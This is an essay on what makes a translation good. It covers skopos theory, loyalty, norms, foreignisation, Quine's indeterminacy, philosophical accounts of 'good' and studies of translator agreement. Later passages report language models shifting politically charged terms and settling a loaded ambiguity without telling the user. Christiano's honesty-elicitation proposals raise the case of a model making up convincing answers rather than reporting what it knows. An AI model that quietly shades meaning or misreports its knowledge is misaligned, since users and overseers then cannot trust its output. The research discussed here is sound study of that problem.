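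Reiß and Vermeer consider an action completely successful if producer and recipient both find it acceptable and neither "protests". Hōne Heke, the first chief to sign at Waitangi, protested in 1844 and 1845, when he and his allies repeatedly cut down the flagstaff that flew the British flag. But the translation was a success until then by this test, and readers who have been misled don't protest until they find out.

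A skopos theorist can answer that a treaty exists so that two parties agree to the same terms. Signatures are only evidence of agreement, so a translation that won them by hiding the terms failed. This is a good answer, but it replaces the purpose the client may have had with one the client ought to have had, and the skopos rule gives no grounds for preferring the second. Reiß and Vermeer do say that purposes must be "justifiable (reasonable)", but elsewhere they explain reasonable action as action that fits the norms of the given culture. Two cultures met at Waitangi, and a British official of 1840 could have justified many purposes by the norms of his own.

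### Nord's reply: loyalty

In Schäffner's summary, the client has the main role in deciding a translation's purpose, because the client's needs determine the skopos. Reiß and Vermeer allow the translator to set the purpose or accept someone else's. On both accounts, the readers' needs shape the purpose, but the readers take no part in deciding it.

Nord, a former student of both Reiß and Vermeer, tried to fix this in 1989 by adding a second principle, loyalty. *Function plus Loyalty* (Nord 2007) defines it as translators' responsibility to their partners (the author, the client and the readers). Loyalty limits which purposes a translator may accept. It requires translators to respect the author's intentions and to tell readers about any departure from what they would expect of a translation. *Scopos, Loyalty, and Translational Conventions* describes the latter as a duty not to deceive readers.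 Loyalty does not require translators to do what everyone expects, which is impossible when the partners expect different things.

Nord distinguishes loyalty between people from fidelity between texts. In Paul's letters the Greek word "porneia" covers everything from prostitution to incest. German Bibles traditionally translate it as "Unzucht", an old legal term for punishable sexual practices. Nord thinks that German readers who meet the word feel sure they do nothing of the kind and see no need to change. The translation is therefore faithful to the word but disloyal to Paul, who wrote to make people change. In their 1999 New Testament, Nord and the theologian Klaus Berger instead used modern expressions such as "sex scandal" and explained their approach in the preface. One reviewer called the modernising "completely idiotic". Nord answers that once translators have stated their purpose,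 critics can only judge whether the translation achieves it. This claims too much, because readers can understand a stated purpose and still think it a bad one, as they surely would if a treaty's translator admitted in a preface to softening the terms to get signatures.

Loyalty adds a standard that purpose does not supply. Nord calls it a moral principle, and because it can rule out a client's purpose, it cannot be derived from that purpose. Reiß and Vermeer's original theory allows a translation several ranked purposes, but ranking honesty towards readers first in every brief does not remove the need for such a standard, because someone has to put honesty there even when the client would rather leave it out. Nord's position therefore partly resembles that of translators who believe they owe every client a minimum standard, though her minimum concerns people rather than the text.

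People can also disagree about what loyalty requires. The article in Pneuma Review welcomes the principle because it would "absolutely" exclude any translation that denies or reduces the deity of Christ. Nord and Berger's version of the opening of John's Gospel says that the Word was "of God's kind", where the King James Version has "the Word was God". Nord explains that the Word is like God but not identical with God, and considers this reading loyal both to the author and to lay readers, who need a clear text. Many Christians would probably regard it as a reduction of the kind the article rules out. The article concedes that translators may disagree about whether a choice is loyal or a distortion, and suggests asking colleagues with different theological views to check the work.

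The duty to disclose is easier to apply. If Hobson's government meant more by "sovereignty" than "kāwanatanga" conveyed, and Williams knew it, loyalty required him to tell the chiefs before they signed, even if fewer would then sign.

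## The view that culture and ethics decide what counts as good

Many scholars look for the standard of a good translation outside the client's instructions, either in the culture that receives the text or in what translators owe to other people. If Henry Williams owed the Māori chiefs a warning about "kāwanatanga", for example, he owed it whatever Hobson had asked him to write. This view contains two claims, and either could be true without the other. The descriptive claim is that societies differ in what they accept as a good translation. The ethical claim is that translators have duties to foreign authors and cultures, even where their own society would let them ignore those duties.

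### What norms explain

The descriptive claim owes most to Gideon Toury, whose *The Nature and Role of Norms in Translation* (1995) treats translating as a social role that people have to learn. Every translation must work as a text in the new language and also represent a text from another. These demands often conflict, and if each translator resolved the conflict alone, translations would vary widely. Toury argues that they don't because translators learn norms, which are a community's ideas of what is right, turned into instructions for particular situations. A translator who breaks a norm may face sanctions, such as having to accept revisions or even losing recognition as a translator.

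The most basic norm governs whether a translator gives priority to the norms of the source text and its culture or to those of the receiving culture. Toury calls the first aim adequacy and the second acceptability. In Romans 16:16, "holy kiss" leans towards adequacy and "hearty handshake" towards acceptability. Neither term is praise, so an adequate translation in this sense can be dreadful to read. Most translations mix the two.

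Communities differ in what they expect of a translation. Venuti (1991), in *Genealogies of Translation Theory*, quotes a satirical dialogue from 1798 by the German critic August Wilhelm Schlegel. A Frenchman explains that his compatriots see a foreign author as a stranger in their company, who must dress and behave as they do to please them. The German character calls this narrow-minded. Norms also change, often within a translator's lifetime, and old, current and emerging ones exist side by side. Toury observes that beginners often follow dated norms, sometimes because their teachers do.

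Toury keeps the idea of equivalence but treats it as something that varies with time and place. Norms determine what kind of equivalence translators produce and how much, so a historian can find out which relation translators in a given setting tried to preserve. The best evidence is the translations themselves, because statements about how to translate come from interested parties and tend towards propaganda. On Toury's view, Nida's principles are partly evidence of the norms Nida wanted Bible translators to follow.

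Knowing a culture's norms doesn't settle what a translator should do. In *The ideological manipulation of Hebrew literature in English translation*, Asscher compared Hebrew literary works with the English versions published in the United States in the 1970s and 1980s, and found that the translations subdued historically or ethically charged material for a largely Jewish readership. If this was the norm, a translator who knew it could predict what an editor would accept, but could still ask whether to soften a passage. The norm settles that question only for someone who already believes that translators should give readers what they expect. When several norms compete, the translator also needs a reason to follow one rather than another. Toury also notes that translators who broke a norm have sometimes changed it. If good translation simply meant following the norms of the day, it would be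 hard to count such a change as progress.

The descriptive claim is therefore compatible with all three answers to whether there is a fact about good translation. An absolutist can say some societies have had bad norms. A defender of the purpose-relative answer can treat norms as facts about the audience, which belong in the brief. Only a defender of the no-fact answer has to say there is nothing beyond the norms.

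### Moving the reader or moving the author

The ethical claim usually starts from *On the Different Methods of Translating*, a lecture that Friedrich Schleiermacher, a theologian and translator of Plato, gave in Berlin in June 1813. Schleiermacher argues that a translator must either leave the author in place and bring the reader closer, or leave the reader in place and bring the author closer. He says a translator who switches between these methods will probably fail to bring author and reader together.

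Schleiermacher preferred to move the reader toward the author. The other method aims to write what the Roman historian Tacitus would have written if he had been German. Schleiermacher thought this aim was empty because people form their thoughts in their own language, so nobody can separate Tacitus's thoughts from his Latin. The method also causes a practical problem in comedy. If the new language has no word for a custom, a translator who wants the play to sound native must cut the passage or invent something else.

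Schleiermacher thinks the better aim is to give readers the impression that an educated amateur gets from the original. Such a person reads Latin with pleasure but never forgets that it is foreign. To produce this effect in German, the translator has to bend German towards Latin, which Schleiermacher admits is humiliating for a good writer. He compares such translators to parents who hand their children over to acrobats. The method works only where people want to understand foreign works and the language is flexible enough to bend. He excludes business dealings, which he considers mere "interpreting".

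Schleiermacher would probably have called the hearty handshake an imitation rather than a translation. Like Nida's dynamic equivalence, an imitation is meant to affect its readers as the original affected its own readers, but Schleiermacher says it sacrifices the work's identity.

Schleiermacher's reasons concern understanding and the growth of German more than duty. The French translator and theorist Antoine Berman turned his preference into an obligation. Berman (1985) calls a translation "ethnocentric" if it assimilates the source to the translator's own language and culture, and describes twelve tendencies that deform texts in this way. He takes from the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas the idea that acting ethically means recognising and receiving the Other as Other. On this view, a translator who makes a foreign text sound local fails to respect it, even if every reader likes the result.

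Barbara Godard objects that Berman's "ethical absolute" relies on a "monological" view of truth in translation, one that allows only one voice. People in the foreign culture may disagree about what a text means or which of its features matter, and then a translator who accepts a duty to receive it as foreign must still decide whose reading to preserve.

### Venuti's case against fluency

Lawrence Venuti, who attacked the handshake, turned these ideas against the publishing industry. The argument, drawn from Venuti's essay and from a later chapter, *Invisibility*, runs roughly as follows:

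1. Publishers, reviewers and readers in English call a translation good when it reads as if nobody had translated it.
2. To achieve this, the translator has to rewrite the text by the standards of the new language, with current vocabulary, continuous syntax and one clear meaning.
3. The smoother the result, the less readers notice the rewriting, and the more they take it for the author's own voice.
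4. Readers therefore meet a foreign culture that the translator has made familiar, and publishers favour foreign books that suit this treatment.
5. It is wrong to treat another culture in this way, particularly from a position of power.
6. So translators into dominant languages should write in ways that let readers notice the foreignness of the text.

Good evidence supports the first premise. *Invisibility* quotes some sixty years of reviews of translated novels, in which reviewers praised translations as "crisp", "elegant" and "seamlessly" done, and complained of "wooden" or "clunky" ones. In 2001 Penguin advertised a new *Anna Karenina* with a critic's remark that it read so naturally "you forget it is a translation", and left out the translators' names. Venuti chose the quotations himself, but they would surprise few translators. Google applies the same standard in training through its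 naturalness judge, and researchers have measured a trade-off between fluency and faithfulness in translation systems.

The second premise is true of every translation, including the kind Venuti wants. He concedes this, and gives an example from Schleiermacher's lecture. An English translator wrote "bent toward a foreign likeness". Venuti suggests that "toward a foreign likeness bent", which follows the German word order, would have resisted fluency. But to most English readers this phrase will sound old-fashioned rather than German, and its odd word order will mainly remind them that they are reading a translation.

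If the harm lies in hiding the rewriting, as the third premise suggests, Nord's duty to disclose might be enough. The translator could disclose the rewriting in a preface and then write as smoothly as they liked. Venuti could reply that readers soon forget a preface, while strange sentences keep reminding them of the rewriting. That may be true, but it is a claim about readers' attention, and reviews cannot establish it.

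The argument's moral force depends on the fifth premise, which Venuti's own account of Schleiermacher makes harder to apply. Three months before the lecture, Schleiermacher preached a sermon urging Prussians to fight Napoleon and preserve their own culture. He ended the lecture hoping that Germans would gather the treasures of foreign art and scholarship in their language, at the heart of Europe. Venuti sees this as cultural imperialism, led by a small educated class whose taste few Germans shared. Most middle-class readers preferred Gothic tales, travel books and translated French and English novels. So a translator can keep a text's foreignness visible and still use the translation to glorify their own nation.

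Pym argues in *Cooperation, risk, trust* that translators should have a different moral aim, which is to promote long-term, mutually beneficial cooperation between cultures. On that view, a smooth translation is good whenever it helps people cooperate, and a deliberately strange one is good only if it is worth the extra effort it demands.

### Terrorists, militants and the name of a place

Andrew Chesterman, a translation scholar in Helsinki, sorted such duties into four ethical models. *A technology-oriented mapping of the language and translation industry* (Rivas Ginel, Hackenbuchner and colleagues, 2026) summarises what each puts first. The ethics of representation requires fidelity and truth. The ethics of service stresses usefulness to the client, including meeting deadlines. The ethics of communication prioritises understanding between cultures. Under norm-based ethics, translators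 should be trustworthy professionals with reliable judgement.

Suppose a Hebrew newspaper column says that soldiers arrested three "mehablim" in "Yehuda ve-Shomron". Literally, that means three terrorists in Judea and Samaria, the Israeli government's name for the West Bank without East Jerusalem. The place name is official and common in Hebrew, but in English it usually marks the speaker as a supporter of Israel's claim to the land, so even a literal translation adds that implication. "West Bank" is the usual term in English-language news, but Hebrew has an equivalent phrase that the columnist did not use. Translating "mehablim" as "militants" would remove the columnist's accusation, and "armed men" may be untrue.

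A translator who puts representation first will keep "terrorists in Judea and Samaria", because English readers should learn how this columnist talks. Under the ethics of service, the translator does what the client needs, and a news agency's style guide might require "militants in the West Bank". A translator who cares most about communication might write "Judea and Samaria, as Israel calls the West Bank", which helps readers find the place but treats "West Bank" as its real name. Norm-based ethics doesn't settle the choice, because readers probably expect both familiar place names and an accurate report of what the columnist wrote.

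Chesterman (2017) acknowledges that the four models are incompatible in several respects and apply to different ranges of cases. He proposes a fifth, based on a professional commitment to excellence, with an oath like the one doctors take. His *An ethical decision* compares how different models would handle a real case, in which the German translator of a Finnish novel had to consider how readers might react. An oath may get translators to take such decisions seriously, but two who had sworn it could still choose different words for the arrested men.

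The choice between "tu" and "vous" is easier, because it usually helps to learn who is speaking to whom. In the Hebrew example, two translators can agree about where the arrests happened and what the men had done, and still disagree about the English. This is a contested value judgment, meaning that informed people disagree about what matters and no further fact about the texts settles the question. A news agency can settle it for its staff by imposing a house style, but people who dislike the style will not think the agency has discovered the correct translation.

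Language models now make these choices too. *Comparative Analysis of Ideological Moderation and Bias in LLM Translation* (Levit, Zhitomirsky-Geffet and Pshititsky, 2026) examines how ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 translated politically sensitive texts between Hebrew and English. It compares each translation with its source, looking at how the models handled terms such as "terrorist", "militant" and "Judea and Samaria". ChatGPT-4 tended to moderate texts in a left-leaning direction when translating into English, and showed a right-leaning bias when translating into Hebrew. The other two models stayed closer to the source. Newer models have since replaced all three.

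ChatGPT-4 may have favoured acceptability in Toury's sense, replacing charged terms with whatever is usual in the target language. It would then tend to write "West Bank" in English and "Yehuda ve-Shomron" in Hebrew, so its apparent bias would be left-wing in English and right-wing in Hebrew. This is a simpler explanation than political views that change with the language. The scarcity of Hebrew training text, which Levit and colleagues discuss as a difficulty, may also play a part. They treat faithful representation as the ethical standard, so a model that keeps the literal term does well. That standard is defensible, but it belongs to one of Chesterman's four models of translation ethics, and the literal English term in this example is itself politically charged.

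A human translator could ask the newspaper what it wants. In *We're Cooked!*, Gorovaia, Henestrosa and Yamshchikov (2026) tested how often newer models ask for clarification. They asked eight models, in 17 languages, to translate recipes into the language of an unnamed "enemy", "aggressor", "coloniser" or "neighbour". The models often picked a language, most commonly Russian, though GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked for clarification more than the others. All eight linked requests in Ukrainian with Russian and requests in Hebrew with Arabic.

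Few people would write such a request. The 15,680 responses are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because each model received 196 different requests ten times each, at a setting meant to remove most of the randomness from its answers. Even so, the experiment shows that a model may resolve a politically loaded ambiguity without telling the user that it had a choice. In *ETHICA-MT*, Asscher, Ahmad and colleagues examine whether models can follow a stated ethical approach when such duties conflict.

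Rivas Ginel and colleagues suspect that automation is narrowing what people value in translators towards the ethics of service, which stresses speed and delivery. Their interviews with 29 translators, managers and academics support this only in part. Of the labels they gave to the answers, 48% concerned adapting to new tools, 26% human value, such as expertise and judgement, and 14% efficiency. People may say little about speed because they take it for granted.

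### Readers who need a smooth text

A migrant who receives a letter from a hospital needs to know when to come and what to bring, and she doesn't need a translator to remind her that the hospital is foreign. Patients are better off reading "tension basse" in a leaflet than "hypotension", and the Xhosa speakers who puzzled over "out of place in the world" would have benefited from a more natural phrase. These readers have little power, and a deliberately strange translation would make their lives harder to serve a principle they never chose. Venuti complains that Schleiermacher wrote for connoisseurs, but a style that resists easy reading seems likely to favour the same people.

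A defender of Venuti can reply that his argument concerns dominant languages absorbing weaker ones. When a British hospital has a letter translated into Somali, the dominant language is the source, so a translator who writes natural Somali is not erasing a weaker culture. Schleiermacher, too, would have classed the letter as business. The translator can also write smoothly and still be open about the translation, for instance by adding a line that says the letter is a translation and gives a number to call if anything is unclear.

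I think this reply succeeds for the hospital letter, but it limits Venuti's conclusion.

*Invisibility* describes fluency as the dominant standard for technical texts and restaurant menus as well as novels. If fluency is fine in a hospital letter, it cannot be wrong in itself. Whether it does harm then depends on the kind of text, who will read it and which of the two languages is dominant. A translation brief can state all three, but a client who writes one has no particular reason to protect the foreign author.

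The same migrant may later be the author. When she applies for asylum, an interpreter puts her account into English for an official who will decide whether to believe it. If the interpreter makes a halting, roundabout story sound confident, the official judges a witness who doesn't sound like her. But the official may take her hesitations and unfamiliar turns of phrase for evasion if the interpreter keeps them all. Berman's principle favours keeping them, though the applicant's lawyer might well prefer the smoother version. Under Nord's principle of loyalty, the interpreter should at least tell both the official and the applicant where the English is smoother than what she said.

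## Whether there is any fact to find

*Word and Object* (1960), by the American philosopher W. V. Quine, contains the best-known argument that there is no fact about which translation is correct. Quine imagined a linguist who has no language in common with the people she is translating, and concluded that part of what she is looking for does not exist. If his argument succeeds, it might seem to prove that there is no fact about which translation is good either.

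### The linguist and the rabbit

The linguist arrives among people whose language no outsider has learned. She has no interpreter, so she can only watch what happens and listen to what people say. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai", and she writes down "Rabbit" as a first guess.

The linguist can't learn much just by listening. The language may have separate one-word sentences for "Animal", "White" and "Rabbit", and a speaker who sees a white rabbit will use only one of them. To learn that he would have accepted the others too, she has to ask "Gavagai?" in many situations and see whether he agrees, which requires telling "yes" from "no". Suppose people always answer "Evet" or "Yok". Quine suggests that she repeat speakers' own remarks back to them. If they usually reply "Evet", it probably means "yes".

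She can use tests like these to translate sentences about things in plain view, such as "It's raining". She can also find the word for "not", because adding it turns sentences that people accept into sentences they reject, and vice versa. To go further, she has to divide the speech into words and guess which English words match them. She ends up with a manual, made up of a dictionary and a grammar, that gives an English sentence for every sentence in the language.

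Quine argues that two linguists could write manuals that both fit everything the speakers are disposed to say, yet translate many sentences in incompatible ways. Wherever there is a rabbit, there are also undetached parts of a rabbit, and "gavagai" might refer to those. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at some of its parts. Asking the speakers questions doesn't settle the meaning either. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, a linguist points to the ear, then to the foot, and asks whether this gavagai is the same as that one. A "yes" seems to show that the word means the whole animal, but her rival can translate the words for "is the same as" by "is part of the same rabbit as", which makes "yes" the right answer about rabbit parts too.

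*Quine's indeterminacies* (2013) describes an example from a real language, the Japanese for "five oxen". Japanese uses a word called a classifier when counting things. On one account, the classifier combines with the number to make a form of "five" used for animals, and the noun means "ox". On the other account, the noun is a mass word like "cattle", and the classifier works like "head" in "five head of cattle". A translator can write "five oxen" on either account, and Quine said that there is "no question of right and wrong" between them.

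In both examples the manuals disagree about the parts of a sentence but agree about its overall message. Quine also believed that manuals could disagree about the message, so that a sentence's translation was true in one and false in the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine*, he had no real examples of this, because an example would require a rival manual for a whole language, and he later called the claim a "conjecture". His main argument for it was that two scientific theories might agree on every possible observation. A linguist who had translated all the speakers' observations could then attribute either theory to the speakers.

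### Missing evidence and missing facts

Noam Chomsky objected that the evidence in any science fits more than one theory, yet nobody infers that there are no facts about trees. Quine replied that once we accept a theory of nature, it settles what is true about trees, rabbits and brains. He thought both manuals would still fit even if the linguist knew all of those truths, so more evidence would not settle the choice between them. He also held that every real difference involves some physical difference, so if all the physical facts leave the choice of manual open, there is nothing for either manual to be right about.

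This conclusion depends on what the tests cover. Dolan (1967) argued that people learning a language may well use information that Quine's criteria leave out. Other critics say that speakers know what they themselves mean, which would be hard to explain if there were no fact about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a manual must also preserve the links between sentences, since a person who accepts one sentence is more likely to accept certain others. It is far from obvious that two manuals could meet all these requirements and still give whole sentences different meanings.

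The most useful reply comes from Quine's student Donald Davidson, who agreed that rival interpretations would always be possible but denied that this makes meaning unreal. A room at 20 degrees Celsius is also at 68 degrees Fahrenheit, but it still has a temperature, and we only have to choose a scale and keep to it. In Davidson's deliberately odd example, "Rome" refers to an area 100 miles south of Rome, and "is a city in Italy" applies to areas 100 miles south of Italian cities. "Rome is a city in Italy" is still true, because the two changes cancel out. This answers the examples of the rabbit parts and the oxen. Quine had only a conjecture that manuals could also give whole messages different meanings, but Davidson's reply is less convincing there, because Celsius and Fahrenheit readings of the same room never lead to different predictions about whether the pipes will freeze.

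### What the argument leaves standing

Even if Quine was right, most practical judgments of translation quality still hold. He warned readers not to confuse his thesis with the platitude that a sentence can have several acceptable translations. The choice between "tu" and "vous" is an example of the platitude. French speakers react differently to the two words, so there are plenty of facts about what each one conveys.

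The worst errors in translating a medicine leaflet are also matters of fact by Quine's standard. A translation that drops "not" fails one of the linguist's earliest tests. A translation that turns five tablets into fifty also fails, because speakers who see five tablets on a table will not agree that there are fifty.

Even where the manuals differ, readers can compare the translations. "Take one tablet" and "Take one complete set of undetached tablet parts" might fit a Spanish leaflet equally well by Quine's tests, but patients are better off with the first. Quine's own criteria for successful communication were also practical. They were smooth conversation, predictable reactions and plausible testimony, and he thought translators could achieve these, perhaps in more than one way.

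Quine's argument does threaten a common defence of the absolute answer. If the source has no single meaning, nobody can define a good translation as one in which that meaning has been "transferred completely". A defender would have to appeal instead to what speakers and readers do with the two texts. But the argument supports the view that quality is a matter of taste less than it might seem to. Even if every Greek word had one exact meaning, Nida and Venuti would still disagree about the hearty handshake, because they disagree about what the translator should do with that meaning.

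### A translation that nobody can check

In 2020 Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop training from human feedback, described another translation problem without an interpreter. Suppose we have a lot of text in English and a lot in Klingon, the language invented for *Star Trek*, but no translations between them and nobody who knows both. Developers train a language model on all of it until the model can continue a text fluently in either language. The model has probably learned a lot about what Klingon sentences mean, because knowing the meaning helps it predict what comes next. Christiano asked how anyone could train it to explain those sentences in English as well as it can.

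Preference tuning fails because judges who know no Klingon can only pick whichever of two English explanations of a Klingon sentence sounds better. Christiano also considers debate, a method in which two models argue before a human judge. One model claims that "qapla" means a great success and the other that it means a minor success. Each can quote sentences containing the word, but any one sentence is weak evidence, so the judge would have to weigh very many. To interpret each sentence, the debaters must also agree on what its other words mean. Another option is to have the model complete an English sentence about what researchers concluded a Klingon phrase means. At best, the completion predicts what human researchers would conclude, and the model may have learned more than that.

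Christiano had a "vague hope" of training a second model to give a person explanations, rewarding the model when its explanations helped that person predict the next word of a Klingon text. But the model might supply the predictions without explaining anything. Developers would need a way to favour real explanations, and Christiano had no credible method for that.

He allows that a word may have no neat English counterpart. The model's explanation might be tentative, for example that a word names a small animal, perhaps something like a frog. But he assumes the model could give a good explanation even though no person could confirm it. Quine's linguist, by contrast, would still have to choose between "rabbit" and "rabbit parts" after making every possible observation, because according to Quine nothing makes either translation correct.

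Christiano's assumption is compatible with Quine's views. In a passage quoted in *Quine's indeterminacies*, Quine says that sameness of meaning has an answer only so far as people's speech dispositions settle it, "known or unknown", which allows for facts that nobody knows. If "qapla" means a great success, Klingon writers will use it after triumphs, and if it means a minor one, they will use it after narrow escapes. If a model tells the judge it means "great success" but predicts Klingon text as if the success were minor, its report is false. If two English explanations fit exactly the same use of Klingon in every possible situation, there might be no fact about which one was correct. Describing a model's internal states in English is also a kind of translation, so Quine's argument applies to that too.

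The Treaty of Waitangi raises the same kind of question as "qapla". In February 1840, someone could have asked a chief whether a governor with "kāwanatanga" could overrule him on his own land. Nobody can ask now, but many chiefs would have had a definite answer. Others may never have thought about it, and for them the question may have no answer.

| Question | Can anyone check? | Is there something to check? |
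|---|---|---|
| Has the translated leaflet lost a "not"? | Yes, anyone who reads both languages | Yes |
| Does "qapla" mean a great success or a minor one? | No, in Christiano's example | Yes, if Klingon writers' usage favours one |
| What did the chiefs take "kāwanatanga" to allow? | Only from surviving evidence | Yes, for chiefs who would have had a definite answer |
| Does "gavagai" refer to rabbits or rabbit parts? | No | No, according to Quine |

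When nobody can check a model's answer to a question, developers can still test the model on similar questions with known answers, but this helps only if the original question has a factual answer.

Christiano later proposed an experiment to test whether models report what they know. Researchers would train a model that knows English and French to answer English questions about French sentences. During training, graders would act as if they could look up grammar and literal meaning but knew no other French, so they would grade only answers about those two things. Bilingual judges would then grade the model's answers about tone, such as whether a speaker sounds angry or sad. The model presumably knows something about tone, because tone helps it predict French. If honesty generalises, the model should report that knowledge without any training on questions about tone.

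Christiano guessed that this version would fail. He thought it had a better chance if people also marked down implausible answers about tone, such as a dictionary definition when the question was how the speaker felt. This would leave models that answer truthfully and models that have learned to make up convincing answers, and he hoped that answering truthfully might be easier to learn. A commenter put the chance of a negative result above 80%, while Christiano gave a strong positive result perhaps a 50% chance. He also pointed out that the text models learn from already contains many honest answers to questions about French, so success there might not carry over to subjects that no human understands.

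The experiment needs questions with right answers. "Is she angry or sad?" usually has one, but "Should the subtitle include 'finalement'?" may not. Christiano made a similar distinction when discussing the proposal. He said there is one behaviour we want everywhere from a model when it translates its picture of the world into ours, but not when it makes decisions. A translator who chooses between two accurate French sentences is making a decision.

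### Good as what?

Philosophers have also asked what kind of fact we state when we call something good. Geach, in *Good and Evil* (1956), starts from grammar. If I can see that a distant object is red, and a colour-blind friend with sharper eyes can see that it is a car, together we know that it is a red car. We could not learn that it is a good car by one of us seeing that it is good and the other that it is a car, because the meaning of "good" depends on the noun it describes. "Big" works the same way, since a big flea is not a big animal. Geach concludes that something can be good only as a thing of some kind, such as a car.

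Geach argues that "good" describes things, even though a good knife and a good stomach have nothing obvious in common. Some philosophers had inferred from this that "good" only recommends things. Geach compares it to "the square of". We don't multiply every number by the same number to get its square, but each number has a definite square. In the same way, once we know what kind of thing something is, what makes it a good one does not depend on anybody's tastes. Somebody who cares nothing for cricket can explain what a good batting wicket is, and we can call a man a good burglar without approving of him.

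Geach also argues that someone who doesn't know what a hygrometer is for (measuring humidity) doesn't fully know what the word means, and so can't know what a good hygrometer is. An absolutist about translation could argue that if "translation" also names a thing with a purpose, then anyone who understands the word knows what a good translation is, without needing a brief.

I think the absolutist is partly right, because the word "translation" does imply some purpose, as the teacher's exercise with the missing "not" showed. But translations for a patient and for a court have different purposes, whereas a hygrometer has only one. Asking for a good translation is like asking for the square of some number between 5 and 10. The answer lies between 25 and 100, so 7 is wrong, but we can't give the answer until someone names the number. For a translation, the purpose of the job provides most of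 the missing information, as skopos theory says.

In *Goodness and Advice*, Thomson (1999) asks us to imagine that my football team beats yours in the final. I say "That's good" and you say "That's bad". Thomson doubts that we can settle who is right, because the win is good for me and bad for you, and it isn't clear what else there is to ask. In *Thomson on goodness*, Lenman (2018) summarises her view as the claim that things are only ever good in some way, such as good at football or baking. Thomson suggests that the supposed gap between facts and values comes partly from an "illegitimate abstraction", which leads philosophers to ask whether an event is good without asking for whom or in what way.

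Some quarrels about translation arise because people judge it for different purposes. A smooth English version of an asylum seeker's story may be good for her case but bad as a record of how she spoke. Her lawyer can then call it good and a researcher who studies testimony can call it bad without contradicting each other.

Critics reply that we do use "bad" without such a noun. A nuclear missile may be an excellent missile, and many people would still call it a bad thing. Some translations are similar. If Claudia Orange is right about Waitangi, the Māori text did what Hobson needed, and it was still wrong to mislead the chiefs with it. Geach could answer that the second judgment is about what the translator, Henry Williams, did, and that human acts have their own standard of goodness. We could then say both that the text worked and that Williams acted badly, but this doesn't settle whether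 a translator given the same brief should take the job.

### Facts by a standard, and disputes about the standard

A judgment of the form "good for this purpose by this standard" can be plainly true even while people argue about the standard. An evaluator who despised the Canadian Translation Bureau's old grading rules could still apply them, and be right or wrong about whether a text passed. A columnist who hates a news agency's style guide can truthfully say that "militants in the West Bank" is correct under it.

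Part of that argument is about facts. A marking scheme for patient leaflets might reward elegance and ignore numbers. We could show anyone who wants patients to take the right dose that this scheme is poor, because dangerous leaflets would pass. The dispute is harder to settle when people want different things from the same translation, or rank the same aims differently.

*Essentially Contested Concepts* (Gallie, 1956) describes disputes of this harder kind. If we disagree about whether a picture is painted in oils or tempera, a chemist can settle the matter, because we agree about what the words mean. But a chemist can't settle whether the picture is a work of art if we disagree because we have different ideas of what art is. Gallie thought that for some concepts, including art and democracy, people who use the word properly will dispute its proper use endlessly, and every side may have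 good reasons.

He sets several conditions for such a concept. It must express praise for something complex, whose parts people can describe and rank in different ways. It must be open to change as circumstances change. Each side must know that others contest its use, and all must look back to a shared example of the thing at its best. Their competition should help improve or sustain that achievement. No formula or general rule decides which side is ahead.

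"Good translation" meets most of these conditions. People use it to praise a mixture of accuracy, naturalness, tone and respect for the author, and as Toury showed, ideas about the right mixture change. The shared example is harder to find. Nida had the Bible in mind, Schleiermacher had Plato, and the Bureau had government documents. Without a common example, people may simply be using one phrase for different things, which explains part of the quarrel. Someone who wants a clear hospital letter and someone who wants a Tacitus that still feels Roman are not really competing. But Gallie's account fits well when two translators each want to produce a new *Anna Karenina* for general readers. They agree about what the Russian says and admire the same earlier translations, yet one puts natural English first and the other wants readers to notice Tolstoy's repetitions.

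People who disagree this deeply can still agree on a great deal. In 2000 Andrew Chesterman, known for empirical research, and Rosemary Arrojo, who drew on postmodern theories of the text, published an article in the journal *Target* on the shared ground in translation studies. They contrasted the view that meanings are stable, so translators can find and transfer them, with the view that meanings depend on each act of interpretation, so translators always leave a mark. They drew up thirty theses that both could accept about what translations are, why they look as they do and what effects they have. Other scholars were still replying in the journal the following year.

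Their exchange suggests that translation research can go ahead without an agreed theory of meaning. Researchers can test whether patients take the right dose after reading a leaflet, or measure how much judges agree, without deciding whether meanings are stable. But even if researchers agree on what translations are like and what causes them, they may not agree on what makes one good. Two scholars might accept Asscher's finding that American editions of Hebrew literature softened ethically charged passages. They might also agree that publishers wanted this and that it affected how readers saw Israel, but still disagree about whether the translators should have refused.

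## How far competent judges agree

Claire and Marc, two experienced revisers, are checking a subtitle that translates "I am glad that you agree" as "Ah, super que tu sois d'accord, finalement". Marc marks no errors. Claire marks the full stop as missing, "tu" as too familiar and "finalement" as an addition. Marc agrees about the full stop as soon as he looks again. Claire withdraws her objection to "tu" when she learns that the speaker is talking to a close friend. They still disagree about "finalement", because Marc thinks a subtitler should bring out the sarcasm and Claire thinks a translator should add nothing.

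Their quarrel had three sources, and each responds differently to a second look and to a brief:

| Source of disagreement | After a second look | After a brief |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness (the full stop) | Shrinks | Stays |
| Unstated purposes ("tu") | Stays | Shrinks |
| Different values ("finalement") | Stays | Stays |

This test works only for judges who know their job. A judge who doesn't know that the German "depressiv" suggests an illness will accept the word however often she looks and whatever the brief says, for reasons unrelated to her values. The test also works by elimination, so if Marc overlooks the same error twice, or the brief leaves something out, the resulting disagreement will look like a difference of values. Values can therefore explain at most the disagreement that remains.

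### Experts and crowd workers

*Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag et al., 2021) compared professional translators with crowd workers hired online for small tasks. According to the summary in *Using Model Disagreement to Identify Unstable Regions in MT Evaluation* (Iakivchuk, 2026), the two groups ranked translation systems very differently. The professionals clearly preferred human translations to machine ones, but the crowd workers' ratings did not show this preference. The crowd workers also judged without seeing the rest of the document, while the professionals marked errors with MQM. Because skill, context and method all differed, we can't tell how much skill mattered. Later studies of agreement have mostly used professionals, which removes the largest differences in skill.

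### What changes on a second look

In *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025), 18 professional translators marked errors in news translated from Chinese into English or from English into German. Three translators marked each document. One then revised their own marks, while the other two revised each other's. None of them were told whose marks they were revising.

| What the reviser did | With their own marks | With a colleague's marks |
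|---|---|---|
| Kept them unchanged | 81–83% | 62–67% |
| Changed them | 6–8% | 12–13% |
| Deleted them | 10–11% | 21–25% |
| New marks for every 100 old ones | 30–41 | 55–59 |

(The ranges cover the two language pairs.)

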